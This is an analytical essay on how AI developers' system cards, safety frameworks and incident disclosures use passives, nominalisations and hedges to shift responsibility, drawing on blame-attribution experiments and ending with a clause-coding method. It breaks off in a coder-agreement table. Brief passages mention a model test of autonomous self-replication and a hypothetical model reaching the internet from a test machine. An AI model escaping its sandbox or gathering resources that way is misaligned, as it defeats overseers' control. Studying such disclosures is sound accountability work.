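# How AI companies' safety documents assign responsibility for risk through language

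## The documents and the grammar needed to read them

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish documents about what their models could do wrong, what has already gone wrong, and who dealt with it. Regulators, researchers and journalists rely heavily on these documents because much of the evidence behind them stays inside the company. The wording therefore affects what they can learn about who was responsible. Readers can tell who failed to act if a company writes "we did not enable the safeguard", but not if it writes "the safeguard was not enabled". Linguists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, mainly in newspapers and official texts, and their terms apply to AI documents with little change.

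### What each document is for

A system card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Shorter ones are called "model cards". A card usually comes out with the model, so the company has already decided on release and uses the card to defend that decision. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and found that they work in practice as public arguments for release, though the companies rarely call them that. A good card lets an outsider retrace the argument: which version of the model the company tested, what result it got, what danger level that result fell under, which safeguards it added, and how much risk it thinks is left.

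A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Most frameworks set "capability thresholds", which are levels of ability (helping a novice make a biological weapon, say) at which the company promises extra precautions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the companies set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for stopping development. Readers of a system card also need the framework, because they can't interpret "the model stayed below the threshold" without knowing how the company defines the threshold.

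An incident disclosure is a company's public account of harm or a safety failure involving its models. The company has to explain past events in which particular people acted or failed to act, so a sentence that leaves out the actor omits a fact about the incident.

The company writes all three, even when outsiders did some of the testing. More than 50 outside experts helped test the model for OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023), but OpenAI recruited them and wrote up the results. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) describes the readers as users looking for limits, policymakers looking for claims they can assess, journalists who need something to cite and business customers who want assurance. One text has to serve them all, so a sentence that reassures a customer may also be one that a regulator needs to scrutinize.

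OpenAI's framework provides for internal Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, which would be central to judging any release, but the company does not generally publish them in full. Outsiders also rarely see the exact prompts and tools that testers used to draw out a model's abilities, how the company calibrated its thresholds, the record behind the decision to approve a release, or the monitoring data from after launch. A reader who finds a gap in the wording of the published documents therefore often has no other source to consult. Samadi does not read this withholding as bad faith, and commercial secrecy and security explain much of it.

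### A short history

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers attach a record of one to two pages to each model they release. The first item under the first of its nine headings was the person or organisation that developed the model, partly so that readers could infer conflicts of interest. The paper also said that people affected by a model might use its card "to pursue remedies". Responsibility was therefore part of the idea from the start, but the proposal also let companies withhold private information and proprietary training techniques. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), a proposal from Meta, extended the idea from a single model to the whole system around it, under the name "System Cards". OpenAI acknowledged both kinds of card in a footnote to its GPT-4 document a year later.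 The documents have since grown much longer (Anthropic's card for Claude 4 runs to 124 pages), but not more detailed in every respect. The US telecommunications agency NTIA observed that Meta's card for LLaMA broke the training data down by source, with 67% from a single collection, while the card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a "new mix" of publicly available data. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examined ten cards and three earlier studies of model cards, and found that developers wrote mostly about capability and reliability and tended to say little about fairness, explainability and user autonomy.

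Safety frameworks are newer. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company piloted a framework that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve had published one. Legal duties followed in 2025 and 2026, notably in California and the European Union.

### One event in six sentences

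Suppose that a company is testing a model, and its evaluation team leaves the test machine connected to the internet. Overnight the model reaches an outside website. Now the company has to write this up. The table gives one plain sentence and five rewrites of it. "Agent" has its grammatical meaning here: the person or thing that a sentence presents as doing the action. (Software that carries out tasks by itself is an "AI agent", which is another matter.)

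| Form | Sentence | What a reader learns about who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Active clause | Our evaluation team left the test machine connected to the internet. | The evaluation team did it. |
| Passive with an agent | The test machine was left connected to the internet by our evaluation team. | The evaluation team did it, but the machine comes first. |
| Agentless passive | The test machine was left connected to the internet. | Somebody did it. |
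| Nominalisation | There was a misconfiguration of the test machine. | Something was wrong with the settings. |
| Inanimate subject | A misconfiguration left the test machine connected to the internet. | An error did it, apparently. |
| Model as subject | The model reached the internet from the test machine. | The model did something. The team has gone. |

A passive sentence is harmless if it keeps the "by" phrase, which names who acted. If the writer drops that phrase, the reader no longer knows who acted but can still tell that someone is missing and ask who it was.

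A nominalisation, an action turned into a noun, removes more information. Billig, in *The Language of Critical Discourse Analysis*, borrows the linguist Ronald Langacker's point that the change is easy in only one direction. Any English speaker can turn "police attack protestors" into "an attack on protestors occurred", but a reader who has only the second sentence can't work out that the police did it. A noun also has no tense, so it doesn't show when the action happened. The noun can add a judgement too. "Misconfiguration" means a mistake. If the team left the connection open on purpose because the test ran faster that way, the word is wrong, and the reader has no description of the act to check it against.

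A noun such as "misconfiguration" can look like a cause when it is the subject of a verb. "A misconfiguration left the test machine connected" has a grammatical doer, so the sentence seems complete and readers can easily forget to ask who set up the machine. Billig points to the same pattern in writing about economics, which describes "market forces" as dictating and demanding things that people in fact do by buying and selling.

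The version with the model as subject is the hardest to judge. It is true, since models now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and sometimes the model's own action is the main thing to report. But the sentence describes a later event, and no reader could tell from it alone that an earlier one existed. Judging it depends mainly on whether the company also describes nearby what its own staff did.

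This way of reading goes back to *Language and Control* (1979), by Roger Fowler, Bob Hodge, Gunther Kress and Tony Trew. They argued that when newspapers and officials choose a passive over an active verb, or a noun over a verb, the choice often serves somebody's interest. Billig illustrates the argument with three headlines for one event: "Police Attack Protestors", "Protestors Attacked" and "Attack on Protestors". Only the first shows who was responsible for the attack. Trew examined coverage of a 1975 shooting in Rhodesia, in which police opened fire on demonstrators and killed some of them. Both *The Times* and the *Rhodesian Herald* left the police out of their accounts of the "riots".

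Billig also complains that the scholars who took up this method write in the style they warn against. The word "nominalization" is itself a nominalization, and scholars who use it seldom explain who turned which verb into a noun, or when. Other critics have objected that in some settings a noun hides nothing, which seems right. A passive in a system card proves nothing by itself, and a document that named an agent in every clause would be unreadable.

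### Missing actors

The meaning of a missing actor depends on the rest of the text. In *The representation of social actors*, the linguist Theo van Leeuwen calls an actor suppressed if it appears nowhere in the text, and backgrounded if it is missing from the clause but mentioned elsewhere, so that readers can infer who it is with reasonable, though never total, certainty.

His example of suppression comes from an Australian newspaper feature on immigration. The journalist cites opinion surveys but never mentions who ran them, so readers have one less way to contest the results. "Evaluations showed no significant risk" would also be suppression if a system card never named an evaluator. The GPT-4 card contains a real example of backgrounding. OpenAI writes that "GPT-4 was trained to reduce the model's tendency to hallucinate", meaning its tendency to make things up. The clause has no agent,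 but a few pages earlier the company writes that "we" reduced this tendency, so readers will have little doubt about who did the training. Identifying suppression therefore requires checking the whole document.

More drastically, a writer can leave out the action along with the actor. This omission leaves no trace, and van Leeuwen points out that readers can detect it only by comparing the text with another account of the same events. The sentence about the model reaching the internet is an example if the company never mentions the open connection.

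He also warns against assuming that the grammatical subject is the one who acted. In "the model received instructions from a user to attack the site", the model is the subject, but the user gives the orders. Possessives also obscure who acted, though less noticeably. When OpenAI writes that "our mitigations and processes alter GPT-4's behavior", the company appears only in the word "our". Counting subjects would miss the user in the first example and the company in the second.

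### Hedges and modal verbs

A hedge is a word or phrase that limits how strongly the writer commits to a claim, such as "may" or "we believe". For the GPT-4 card, OpenAI had an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The card reports "the conclusion that the current model is probably not yet capable" of this. "Probably" lowers the certainty, and "not yet" leaves open the possibility that later models will be capable. Both hedges are informative because the tests were preliminary. The noun "conclusion" is more of a problem, because the sentence alone doesn't show whether the Center or OpenAI reached it.

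Modal verbs such as "will", "should" and "may" can express how likely something is or how binding a promise is. "May" expresses likelihood in "the model may give wrong answers", but in "the company may pause development" it concerns a promise, and does not commit the company to pausing. Among the passages that METR collected, Amazon writes that when a model crosses a critical threshold "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". "Will" is firm and the sentence names who will act, though "appropriate" leaves a lot to Amazon's discretion. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". California's legislators, who can compel companies, wrote that a large developer "shall" publish a framework and comply with it.

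### Responsibility and accountability

Responsibility is a duty to prevent harm, while accountability is the obligation to explain a harm and face consequences for it. The difference matters a good deal for safety documents, but people use the two words interchangeably, and several languages, including French, German and Japanese, have no exact equivalent for "accountability".

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about the European Union's institutions, gives the fullest definition of accountability. An actor is accountable when it is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences can be formal, such as fines, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The possibility of a penalty is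 enough, and for Bovens this possibility distinguishes accountability from merely providing information. An actor can be accountable without being to blame, since it may have a good excuse for what it did.

Transparency falls short of this standard because a company can publish a great deal without any particular body having to examine it. A system card that a company writes for the general public, on points of its own choosing, is information. It becomes part of an account when someone, such as a regulator, can respond with questions that the company must answer. The same test applies to apologies. "We take full responsibility for this incident" does well on every grammatical measure, as an active clause with a clear agent and no hedge, but it leaves open what the company did, who can question it, and what happens if the answers are poor.

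## What studies have found about wording and blame

### Accidents with and without an agent

Psychologists have tested whether people blame someone less when an account of an accident doesn't present that person as causing it. The best-known experiments are in Fausey and Boroditsky's *How much for a transitive?* (2010). They gave 236 Stanford students a short story about a Mrs Smith, who gets up from a restaurant table and starts a fire with her napkin. In the agentive version, Mrs Smith is the subject of the verbs that describe the damage: "she toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth too". In the non-agentive version, the candle and tablecloth are the subjects: "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited too". Both versions use the same nouns, verbs and adjectives, and in both Mrs Smith is reaching for the napkin at the time.

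Readers of the agentive version rated her blame at 4.83 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, while readers of the other version rated it at 4.01. The fire had cost the restaurant $1,500. The first group wanted her to pay $935 of it, and the second group $689.

The wording might have affected how much students charged Mrs Smith only because it affected how much they blamed her. To test this, Fausey and Boroditsky told 179 other students that an independent panel had already rated her blame at 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. Students who read the agentive version still charged her more, $731 compared with $578. The panel's rating had a much larger effect than the wording. Students charged her $974 when the panel had rated her blame at 7 and $426 when it had rated it at 1.

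These students had only read about the accident, and the two wordings may have led them to picture it differently. A woman who "flopped her napkin" on a candle sounds clumsier than a woman whose napkin flopped. The third experiment therefore used an event that people could see, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. Nearly all of the 589 participants already knew about it, and about two thirds watched the video during the experiment, either before or after reading. Those who read that Timberlake "tore part of the bodice" gave him 39% of the blame, while those who read that "part of the bodice tore" gave him 30%. The first group proposed fining him $88,818 on average, and the second group proposed $57,989. Watching the video did not remove the difference.

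Readers of the non-agentive text blamed Timberlake less and chance more, but they did not blame Jackson more. They assigned 43% of the blame to chance, compared with 34% among readers of the agentive text. This result seems the most relevant to incident disclosures, where a sentence such as "the safeguard failed" could make the result of a decision look like bad luck.

The experiments cover only some of the constructions called "agentless". "The bodice tore" is an intransitive clause, which cannot name an agent, and Fausey and Boroditsky note that the contrast they tested differs from the one between active and passive. Their results apply directly to "the safeguard failed" but only by analogy to the passive "the safeguard was not enabled".

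They also looked at the records of 197,745 trials at London's central criminal court between 1674 and 1913. Courts convicted in 77% of the cases whose records contained "burned it" and 57% of those with "it burned". This can't show that the verb swayed anyone, because witnesses may have said "burned it" when the defendant had plainly done it. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* offers some evidence for that explanation. Participants watched somebody cause damage on purpose, cause it by accident, or stand by, and then described what had happened. Those who thought it was intentional were more likely to choose agentive verbs. *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, by Zhou, Smith and Lee, examined over 22,000 accounts of disputes on a forum where users judge whether the writer was in the wrong. The writers' use of the passive about themselves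 differed between accounts that drew different verdicts, but their conduct presumably differed too, so the same caution applies. Similarly, an engineer who writes "the safeguard failed" may sincerely see the event as an accident.

The basic effect has held up fairly well in English. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the two restaurant experiments with a large sample of Americans and got the original results. *'He Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'* (Sudo, Durant and colleagues, 2019) also found the effect among American undergraduates, whose judgements depended on the protagonist's race as well. The evidence in Croatian is weaker. When the 2022 replication tested Croatian students in their own language, it found a smaller effect on blame and none on financial liability. *The role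 of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame* (Posavec) then tested other accidents in Croatian and found an effect on blame for only some of them. The sums from the Stanford experiments may therefore not carry over to a regulator reading a translation.

### Leaving out the police

Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025), in *Officer-Involved*, tested wordings closer to those in safety documents. In March 2022 they showed 2,402 American adults a short news story about a real police killing, with the names removed. Each person read one of four versions: an active clause, a passive that mentioned the officer, a passive that mentioned only an "officer-involved shooting", or an intransitive clause in which the man "died" in such a shooting.

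Readers of the two versions that did not say who acted were 9 percentage points less likely than readers of the active version to hold the officer morally responsible, a fall of 13%. Their support for police department penalties fell by 7%, and for legal penalties by 8%. The passive that kept "by a police officer" made no significant difference to any of these judgements. A passive that names who acted therefore seems to have little effect on blame, and a search for passives alone would pick up many sentences that do not soften readers' judgements.

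Facts about the event mattered at least as much as wording. Some participants also read that the dead man "was reportedly armed", which lowered the share who held the officer responsible by 9 percentage points, about as much as removing the agent did, and cut support for penalties by around a fifth.

At the end of the survey, participants retold the story in their own words. Two research assistants, who did not know which version each person had read, coded about half of the retellings.

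| Wording of the headline | Retellings that said an officer shot or killed the man | Retellings in the active voice | Retellings with no explicit agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man" | 92% | 73% | 7% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer" | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting" | 90% | 46% | 19% |
| "A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting" | 76% | 38% | 29% |

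The last two columns show that people tend to repeat the grammar they have just read. If journalists do the same, the grammar a company chooses will reach many people who never read the system card.

Moreno-Medina and colleagues used software to label who did what in 466,636 sentences of American television news from 2013 to 2019. Stations used wording that obscured who did the killing at least once in 35.6% of stories about police killings, compared with 28.8% of stories about killings by civilians where a suspect had been identified. The gap was wider in opening sentences and did not depend on who owned the station or how the local audience voted. For six police departments, the researchers also compared the coverage with the department's own statement. The more the department obscured who fired, the more the stations did. This is a correlation, and something about the events themselves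 could have shaped both the statements and the coverage. Still, AI companies are in a similar position to the police departments, since they are usually the first to describe what went wrong and often have most of the evidence.

### When the AI is the subject

The sentence "The model reached the internet" does name an agent, but that agent is the model. Earlier experiments on health messages found that readers assign more responsibility to a thing, such as radon gas, when it is the agent of a verb. Petersen and Almor, in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), asked whether the same happens with an AI, and whether its maker then gets less blame.

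Researchers recruited 157 students at the University of South Carolina and kept the 122 who finished and remembered the story correctly. In the story, Dr. A.I., a chatbot made by a company called Health A.I., recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people are hospitalized and one dies. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", and the company replaced the chatbot as the subject of the opening sentence. Participants then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

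Petersen and Almor conclude that wording that presents an AI as an agent rather than an instrument leads people in general to hold AI companies less responsible. Their data support this only weakly. The company's average rating was 72 when the AI was the agent and 69 when it was the instrument, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The AI's average was 50 in one version and 49 in the other. The predicted effect on the company appears only in a regression model that lets the effect of wording vary with participants' experience of AI, and there it is narrowly significant (p = 0.036). Petersen and Almor object that averages mean little here because many participants chose 0, 50 or 100. This is a fair point, but the company's median ratings, 72 and 71, barely differ either. The result for the AI is somewhat more convincing. Participants with little experience of AI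 gave it more responsibility when it was the agent, as predicted.

In both versions, students held the company more responsible than the AI or the patients. The story may have encouraged this, since both versions end with the families preparing to sue Health A.I. A system card that describes only the model's behaviour would not remind readers of the company in this way, so the experiment may understate the effect of a real document. In the regression model, the effect on the company was stronger among participants with more experience of AI. But most participants were first- and second-year students who rated their experience very low, so the result may not hold for readers who know the field well. It is plausible that saying "the model did it" protects the company, but this evidence is not strong enough to rely on.

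### Objections from linguists

The linguists Kieran O'Halloran and Henry Widdowson have argued that analysts study a text far more closely than ordinary readers do, and so may find concealment in a sentence that doesn't say who acted, even when those readers can easily infer it. In *Mystification and social agent absences* (2005), O'Halloran nonetheless used evolutionary psychology to identify the absences that readers generally do find mystifying, with examples from a British newspaper's campaign to give parents access to data on child sex offenders.

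In the police experiment, 90% of the people who read that a man "was killed in an officer-involved shooting" could later report that an officer had shot or killed him, almost as many as in the active version. Yet readers of this wording judged the officer more leniently than readers of the active version did. Moreno-Medina and colleagues conclude that these readers took in the same basic facts but responded to them differently. The people who watched Timberlake's hand on video are a similar case. Even when people can infer who acted, they seem to assign less blame than they would after reading an active clause.

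The objection still has some force for expert readers. The police survey took about six minutes, whereas a regulator may spend weeks on a document and can ask the company questions. These experiments also used texts of only a few sentences, so they can't show what happens when a company names itself on one page and leaves itself out of the sentences several pages later.

But O'Halloran and Widdowson's point holds only where readers already know enough to infer who was responsible, and readers of AI companies' documents often don't. Readers can usually guess who fired in an "officer-involved shooting", but if a company writes that "the safeguard was not enabled", an outsider may be unable to tell whether its own engineers, a contractor or a business customer should have enabled it.

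Billig's complaint that critics of nominalisation rely on it themselves concerns writers, not readers. He takes his examples from the leading figures in the field. Fowler and his colleagues warned that in formal styles nouns made from verbs, and passives, "are almost invariably found to be prevalent", without saying who finds them. Norman Fairclough, another founder of the method, wrote that both forms "allow the agent of a clause to be deleted", without saying who deletes it. None of them was leaving out the agent to protect anyone. If habit explains their sentences, it may also explain an engineer's similar sentences in a system card.

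Experiments on readers can't answer this objection, because they measure a sentence's effect on its audience and not the writer's reasons for choosing it. The television data are more helpful. Stations obscured the killer more often when the killer was a police officer than when the killer was a civilian, whereas the two rates should have been about equal if habit were the whole explanation. The gap was also roughly twice as large when the victim was unarmed, which is when softer wording would help an officer most. Even so, Moreno-Medina and colleagues say that the exact cause remains uncertain. To support an accusation of concealment, a critic needs at least to compare how the same writer describes different parties' acts.

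Billig also separates several things that scholars lump together as nominalisation, and two of them matter for safety documents. In the first, a writer describes an action in a full clause and then uses a noun as shorthand for it, which hides nothing from anyone who has read the clause. In the second, a writer takes an active clause from someone else's text and turns it into a noun. For example, an outside tester might report that "the company removed the filter", and the company's summary might mention "changes to filtering". A reader who has both texts can see what the company's writer left out.

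### Responsibility in 75 company documents

Researchers who study AI companies' own texts have mostly read them closely for themes. The most thorough such study is *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), a paper for CHI, the main conference on how people interact with computers. The researchers chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because they make widely used chatbots, and left out Microsoft after finding that it wrote mostly for business customers.

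The researchers used Google to search each company's website for seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They took the top 25 results for each company and excluded marketing, duplicates and anything by outside authors. By July 2025 they had 75 documents. Of these, 38 were updates such as blog posts about new policies or committees, 28 were opinion or "perspective" pieces, and 9 were help pages or research. Some were already old. One OpenAI page, for example, calls GPT-4, released in March 2023, "our latest model".

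The first author read a random sample and drafted a list of codes, which are labels for recurring content such as "Developer Responsibility" or "Enforcement Limitations". The first two authors refined the list in two rounds, each time separately coding five more documents per company and comparing their results. The first author then coded the full set alone. Other codes covered how the documents were written, including metaphors and a theme the team called "Cautious Innovation". Finally, the team compared the codes across documents, looking for omissions as well as statements.

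Researchers have found that AI companies spread responsibility for risk very widely. The companies accept some of it themselves. Google writes that "ultimately it is companies and developers who are at the frontline of defense" against bad actors. They also assign some to users. Google warns users not to trust a system more than it deserves and binds them to a policy on prohibited uses. The companies assign the rest to governments, which Anthropic urges to act promptly, and to researchers and civil society.

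Accountability is much harder to find. De and colleagues use Bovens's definition and look for anyone who would face consequences after a harm. In one passage Google promises to "Lead on and help shape responsible governance, accountability, and regulation". Here Google presents accountability as something it will help shape for the whole industry, without identifying anyone who must answer to anyone else. Where Google discusses consequences, it asks governments to be cautious about changing liability law, warning that the wrong rules "might place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety".

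De and colleagues also argue that the companies leave themselves room for failure by presenting AI as unpredictable. OpenAI writes that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that it can't foresee every way people will abuse its technology. This is true, but it also gives the company an explanation in advance for whatever goes wrong. Anthropic compares AI testing to the "continuous radiation monitoring and regular site inspections" at nuclear power stations. The nominalisation "inspections" leaves out who does the inspecting, which is the important part of the comparison because a nuclear plant cannot choose whether outsiders inspect it.

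The companies did support some enforceable rules, including requirements to publish their risk policies and test results, and Google conceded that leaving certain contentious uses of AI to companies alone would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues report these passages but treat most of them as ways for the companies to build authority while limiting outside control. A reader more sympathetic to the companies could take the same passages as sincere, and the study's method can't determine which reading is right.

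The choice of documents affects the main finding. "Responsibility" was one of the search terms, which helps explain why the pages discuss it at length. Companies are also unlikely to use blog posts and opinion pieces to set out who pays when somebody is hurt. Terms of use, contracts and court filings deal with that, but the study did not cover them. The study can support the claim that these three companies' public writing about safety discusses duties much more than consequences, but not that the companies escape consequences.

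De and colleagues did not count passives, nominalisations or any other grammatical form, so their paper does not show how often the companies leave themselves out of their sentences. They also did not test readers, and they say that others could read the texts differently. In their abstract, they say they will explain how authority and responsibility "are discursively established", which is the kind of passive that Billig criticised analysts for using themselves.

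### Two studies of system cards

Few of the 75 documents resemble system cards, which other researchers have examined separately. In the doctoral dissertation *Coordinating Meaning with AI System Cards*, Cyrek (2026) analysed the themes of cards published from 2023 to 2025. Cyrek found that developers had converged on a vocabulary of risk that prioritises catastrophes and leaves out broader harms to society, such as the erosion of people's critical thinking. Cyrek also describes developers as using "empiricism as a shield", meaning that they adopt the conventions of scientific papers and standard tests partly to win outsiders' trust.

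The finding about vocabulary matters for responsibility because a company rarely has to answer for a harm that its documents don't list. The finding probably needs some qualification, since OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o has a section on societal impacts. The claim about a shield is harder to assess because a company that tests its model carefully and one that only wants to look careful may both publish tables of scores, and researchers can't distinguish them by analyzing the themes in the cards.

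Samadi compared the eight release documents and traced how a test result becomes a judgement about safety. The company first condenses its internal evidence into a score or label. It then ties that label to a named policy of its own, adds selected tables and caveats, and presents the release as acceptable. In its card for GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model's overall risk as "medium" because persuasion, the highest-scoring category, scored medium. Samadi worries that readers will remember the label and forget how the company arrived at it. Google split the steps for Gemini 3 Pro across separate documents. It states in the short model card that the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels, but defines those levels in a second report.

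This approach can show where a company's reasoning stops, and readers can check the findings against the documents. But Samadi picked eight documents that differ in age, length and purpose, from GPT-4's 2023 system card to Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, and did not set out to measure grammar. The results therefore can't support some comparisons, such as whether OpenAI leaves itself out of its sentences more often than Anthropic does.

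## Choosing texts and coding who acts

Nobody seems to have published a count of passives or hedges across several companies' system cards. The nearest thing is the website Discourse Depot, which lists an analysis of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 from June 2026. According to the site's page on corpus libraries, Google's Gemini produces the analyses, and the site gathers passages where authors obscure human decisions behind agentless constructions. These passages may be worth reading, but they don't give a rate to compare between companies.

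Anyone who wants that comparison has to do the counting. Much of the work comes before the coding starts.

### Preparing the texts

The research question comes first because it determines what to count. For example, an analyst can count clauses to find out how often OpenAI names itself as the decision-maker when it reports a decision about a model's risk, but that count can't establish whether OpenAI is evasive.

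The documents, and the sections taken from them, have to be comparable. Descriptions of methods use many passives in almost every field. In its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI writes that some tests "were deliberately created to be difficult" and that scientists "were asked to transcribe" laboratory protocols, and neither passive is an attempt to avoid responsibility. A card with forty pages of tests would look more evasive than a two-page model card even if both companies described their decisions in the same way. Comparing introductions with introductions is safer. A mechanical rule for choosing texts, like the one De and colleagues used, also stops the analyst from picking out the worst passages.

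The next step is to save a dated copy of every document, because companies change files without saying so. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the safety frameworks of twelve companies and stored each file with a hash, a short code that changes if the file does. Companies had replaced nine files at the same address or under the same version label. Most of the changes were trivial, such as a corrected surname, but Meta had deleted a few words so that its framework no longer covered models that only match the most capable ones. xAI's August 2025 framework listed the organisations with which the topics for its biological-weapons filter "were identified". Within about two days, xAI had removed "AISI", a common abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, from the list. Zhu classed this edit as immaterial, which was reasonable in a study of commitments, but it would count in a study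 of who acts because it removed an outside body from the account of who did the work.

The next step is to split the text into units. Zhu's unit was the commitment, and one condition was that the company be the grammatical subject. Read strictly, that rule excludes every agentless passive, so it suits a study of promises but would not work for a study of missing actors. The size of the unit also affects the results. When Zhu counted by commitment, 64% of material changes were not clearly identified in companies' own accounts of their revisions. When Zhu counted by section, the figure was 49%.

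The clause works best as the unit for coding who acts. A clause is a verb with its subject and whatever belongs to them. Verbs that share a subject and an auxiliary ("you can steer and interact") count as one clause. Infinitives and phrases such as "without losing context" stay with the clause they belong to. Participles such as "designed to" get their own row because they often leave out who acted.

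### The coding sheet

Each clause gets one row. The top of the sheet records the document, the section, the publication date and the date of the saved copy.

| Column | What to enter | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What somebody or something does, in a word or two | Enter "state" if the clause only describes what something is like |
| Grammatical subject | The subject of the verb | Enter "none" for a participle without a subject |
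| Who acted | The person, organisation or model that in fact did it | Use the whole document and other accounts, and enter "unknown" rather than guess |
| Status | Named, backgrounded or suppressed | A "by" phrase counts as named, and so does a subject carried over by "and" or "but"; search the whole document before entering "suppressed" |
| Hedge | The exact words | "Can" is not a hedge when it means ability |
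| Risk placed in | Model, users, surroundings or company decisions | Leave blank unless the clause indicates where the danger comes from |

The sheet has no column for passives. Comparing the second column with the third works better because it also finds active clauses in which the subject isn't the one who acted. This version has no rows for nouns such as "launch". In an incident disclosure, a noun like "misconfiguration" may stand for the main event, so a coder should add a row for every noun that replaces an action.

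### The introduction to GPT-5.3-Codex, clause by clause

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a model for writing software whose release led to a legal dispute over the company's safety promises. Its eight-sentence introduction uses "High" to mean a capability threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The coding checks whether OpenAI names itself when it reports what it decided and did.

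Section 1, published 5 February 2026, copy saved 29 May 2026:

| No. | Clause | Action | Subject | Who acted | Status | Hedge | Risk placed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.3-Codex is the most capable agentic coding model to date | state | GPT-5.3-Codex | | | | |
| 2 | combining the frontier coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with … | state | none | | | | |
| 3 | This enables it to take on long-running tasks | take on tasks | This | model | named | | |
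| 4 | that involve research, tool use, and complex execution | state | that (tasks) | | | | |
| 5 | you can steer and interact with GPT-5.3-Codex | steer | you | user | named | | |
| 6 | while it's working | work | it (model) | model | named | | |
| 7 | it is being treated as High capability on biology | treat as High | it (model) | OpenAI | backgrounded | | model |
| 8 | and is being deployed with the corresponding suite of safeguards | deploy | it, carried over | OpenAI | backgrounded | | |
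| 9 | we use for other models in the GPT-5 family | use | we | OpenAI | named | | |
| 10 | It does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement | state | It (model) | | | | model |
| 11 | This is the first launch | state | This | | | | |
| 12 | we are treating as High capability in the Cybersecurity domain | treat as High | we | OpenAI | named | | model |
| 13 | activating the associated safeguards | activate | none | OpenAI | backgrounded | | |
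| 14 | We do not have definitive evidence | state | We | | | not definitive | |
| 15 | that this model reaches our High threshold | state | this model | | | | model |
| 16 | but are taking a precautionary approach | take precautions | We, carried over | OpenAI | named | | |
| 17 | because we cannot rule out the possibility | rule out | we | OpenAI | named | cannot rule out | |
| 18 | that it may be capable enough to reach the threshold | state | it (model) | | | may | model |
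| 19 | Our safeguards for high capability in cybersecurity rely on a layered safety stack | state | Our safeguards | | | | model |
| 20 | designed to impede and disrupt threat actors | design | none | OpenAI | backgrounded | | users |
| 21 | while we work to make these same capabilities as easily available as possible | work | we | OpenAI | named | | |

Of the 21 clauses, nine describe a state and twelve report an action. OpenAI performs nine of the twelve actions, and it is named in five and backgrounded in four. The model acts twice and the user once. No actor is suppressed. Three clauses contain hedges, all about whether the model reaches the cybersecurity threshold. Six clauses place risk in the model and one places it in harmful users. None places it in the model's surroundings or in OpenAI's decisions.

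Clauses 7 and 12 describe the same kind of decision, but in the introduction OpenAI names itself only in the one about cybersecurity. In section 5 of the card, however, it writes "We are also treating" the model as High in biology and chemistry, and it repeats the point a few lines later. It would therefore be unfair to quote only the introduction as a sign that the company was distancing itself from the biology rating. A coder who read only the introduction might well have entered "suppressed", even though OpenAI names itself later.

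The passive may also have a more ordinary explanation. The model is the topic of that paragraph, and the biology rating was routine by then ("Like other recent models"). The cybersecurity rating was OpenAI's first, and the company may have wanted credit for caution. The coding can't show which explanation is right, or whether both are.

Clause 10 may matter more to an overseer, although the coding sheet records nothing missing there. OpenAI reports that the model "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement". The same introduction explains how sure OpenAI is about cybersecurity, but it doesn't hedge the self-improvement claim, mention a test or say who judged the result. The clause therefore omits the assessment as well as whoever made it. A coder can note this in the margin, but it won't show up in the totals.

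Four of the nine actions (44%) have no named actor. If the nine were a random sample from the whole card, the 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 73%, but they aren't random, since introductions are where companies summarise their decisions. The result also depends heavily on how clause 13 is coded. Nobody is named there as activating the safeguards, but "we" appears a few words earlier in the same sentence, and a coder who accepts that as naming OpenAI gets three out of nine, or 33%. The passage doesn't show that OpenAI leaves itself out more than Anthropic does, or more than it used to, which would require coding many introductions in the same way.

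### Agreement between two coders

Judgement calls like the one about clause 13 are the reason for a second coder. This person should get a random sample of clauses, the full documents and the written rules, but not the first coder's answers. Suppose that two people each code 50 clauses for whether the actor is named or missing:

| | Coder B: named | Coder B: missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: named | 30 | 6 | 36 |
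| Coder A: missing | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 34 | 16 | 50 |

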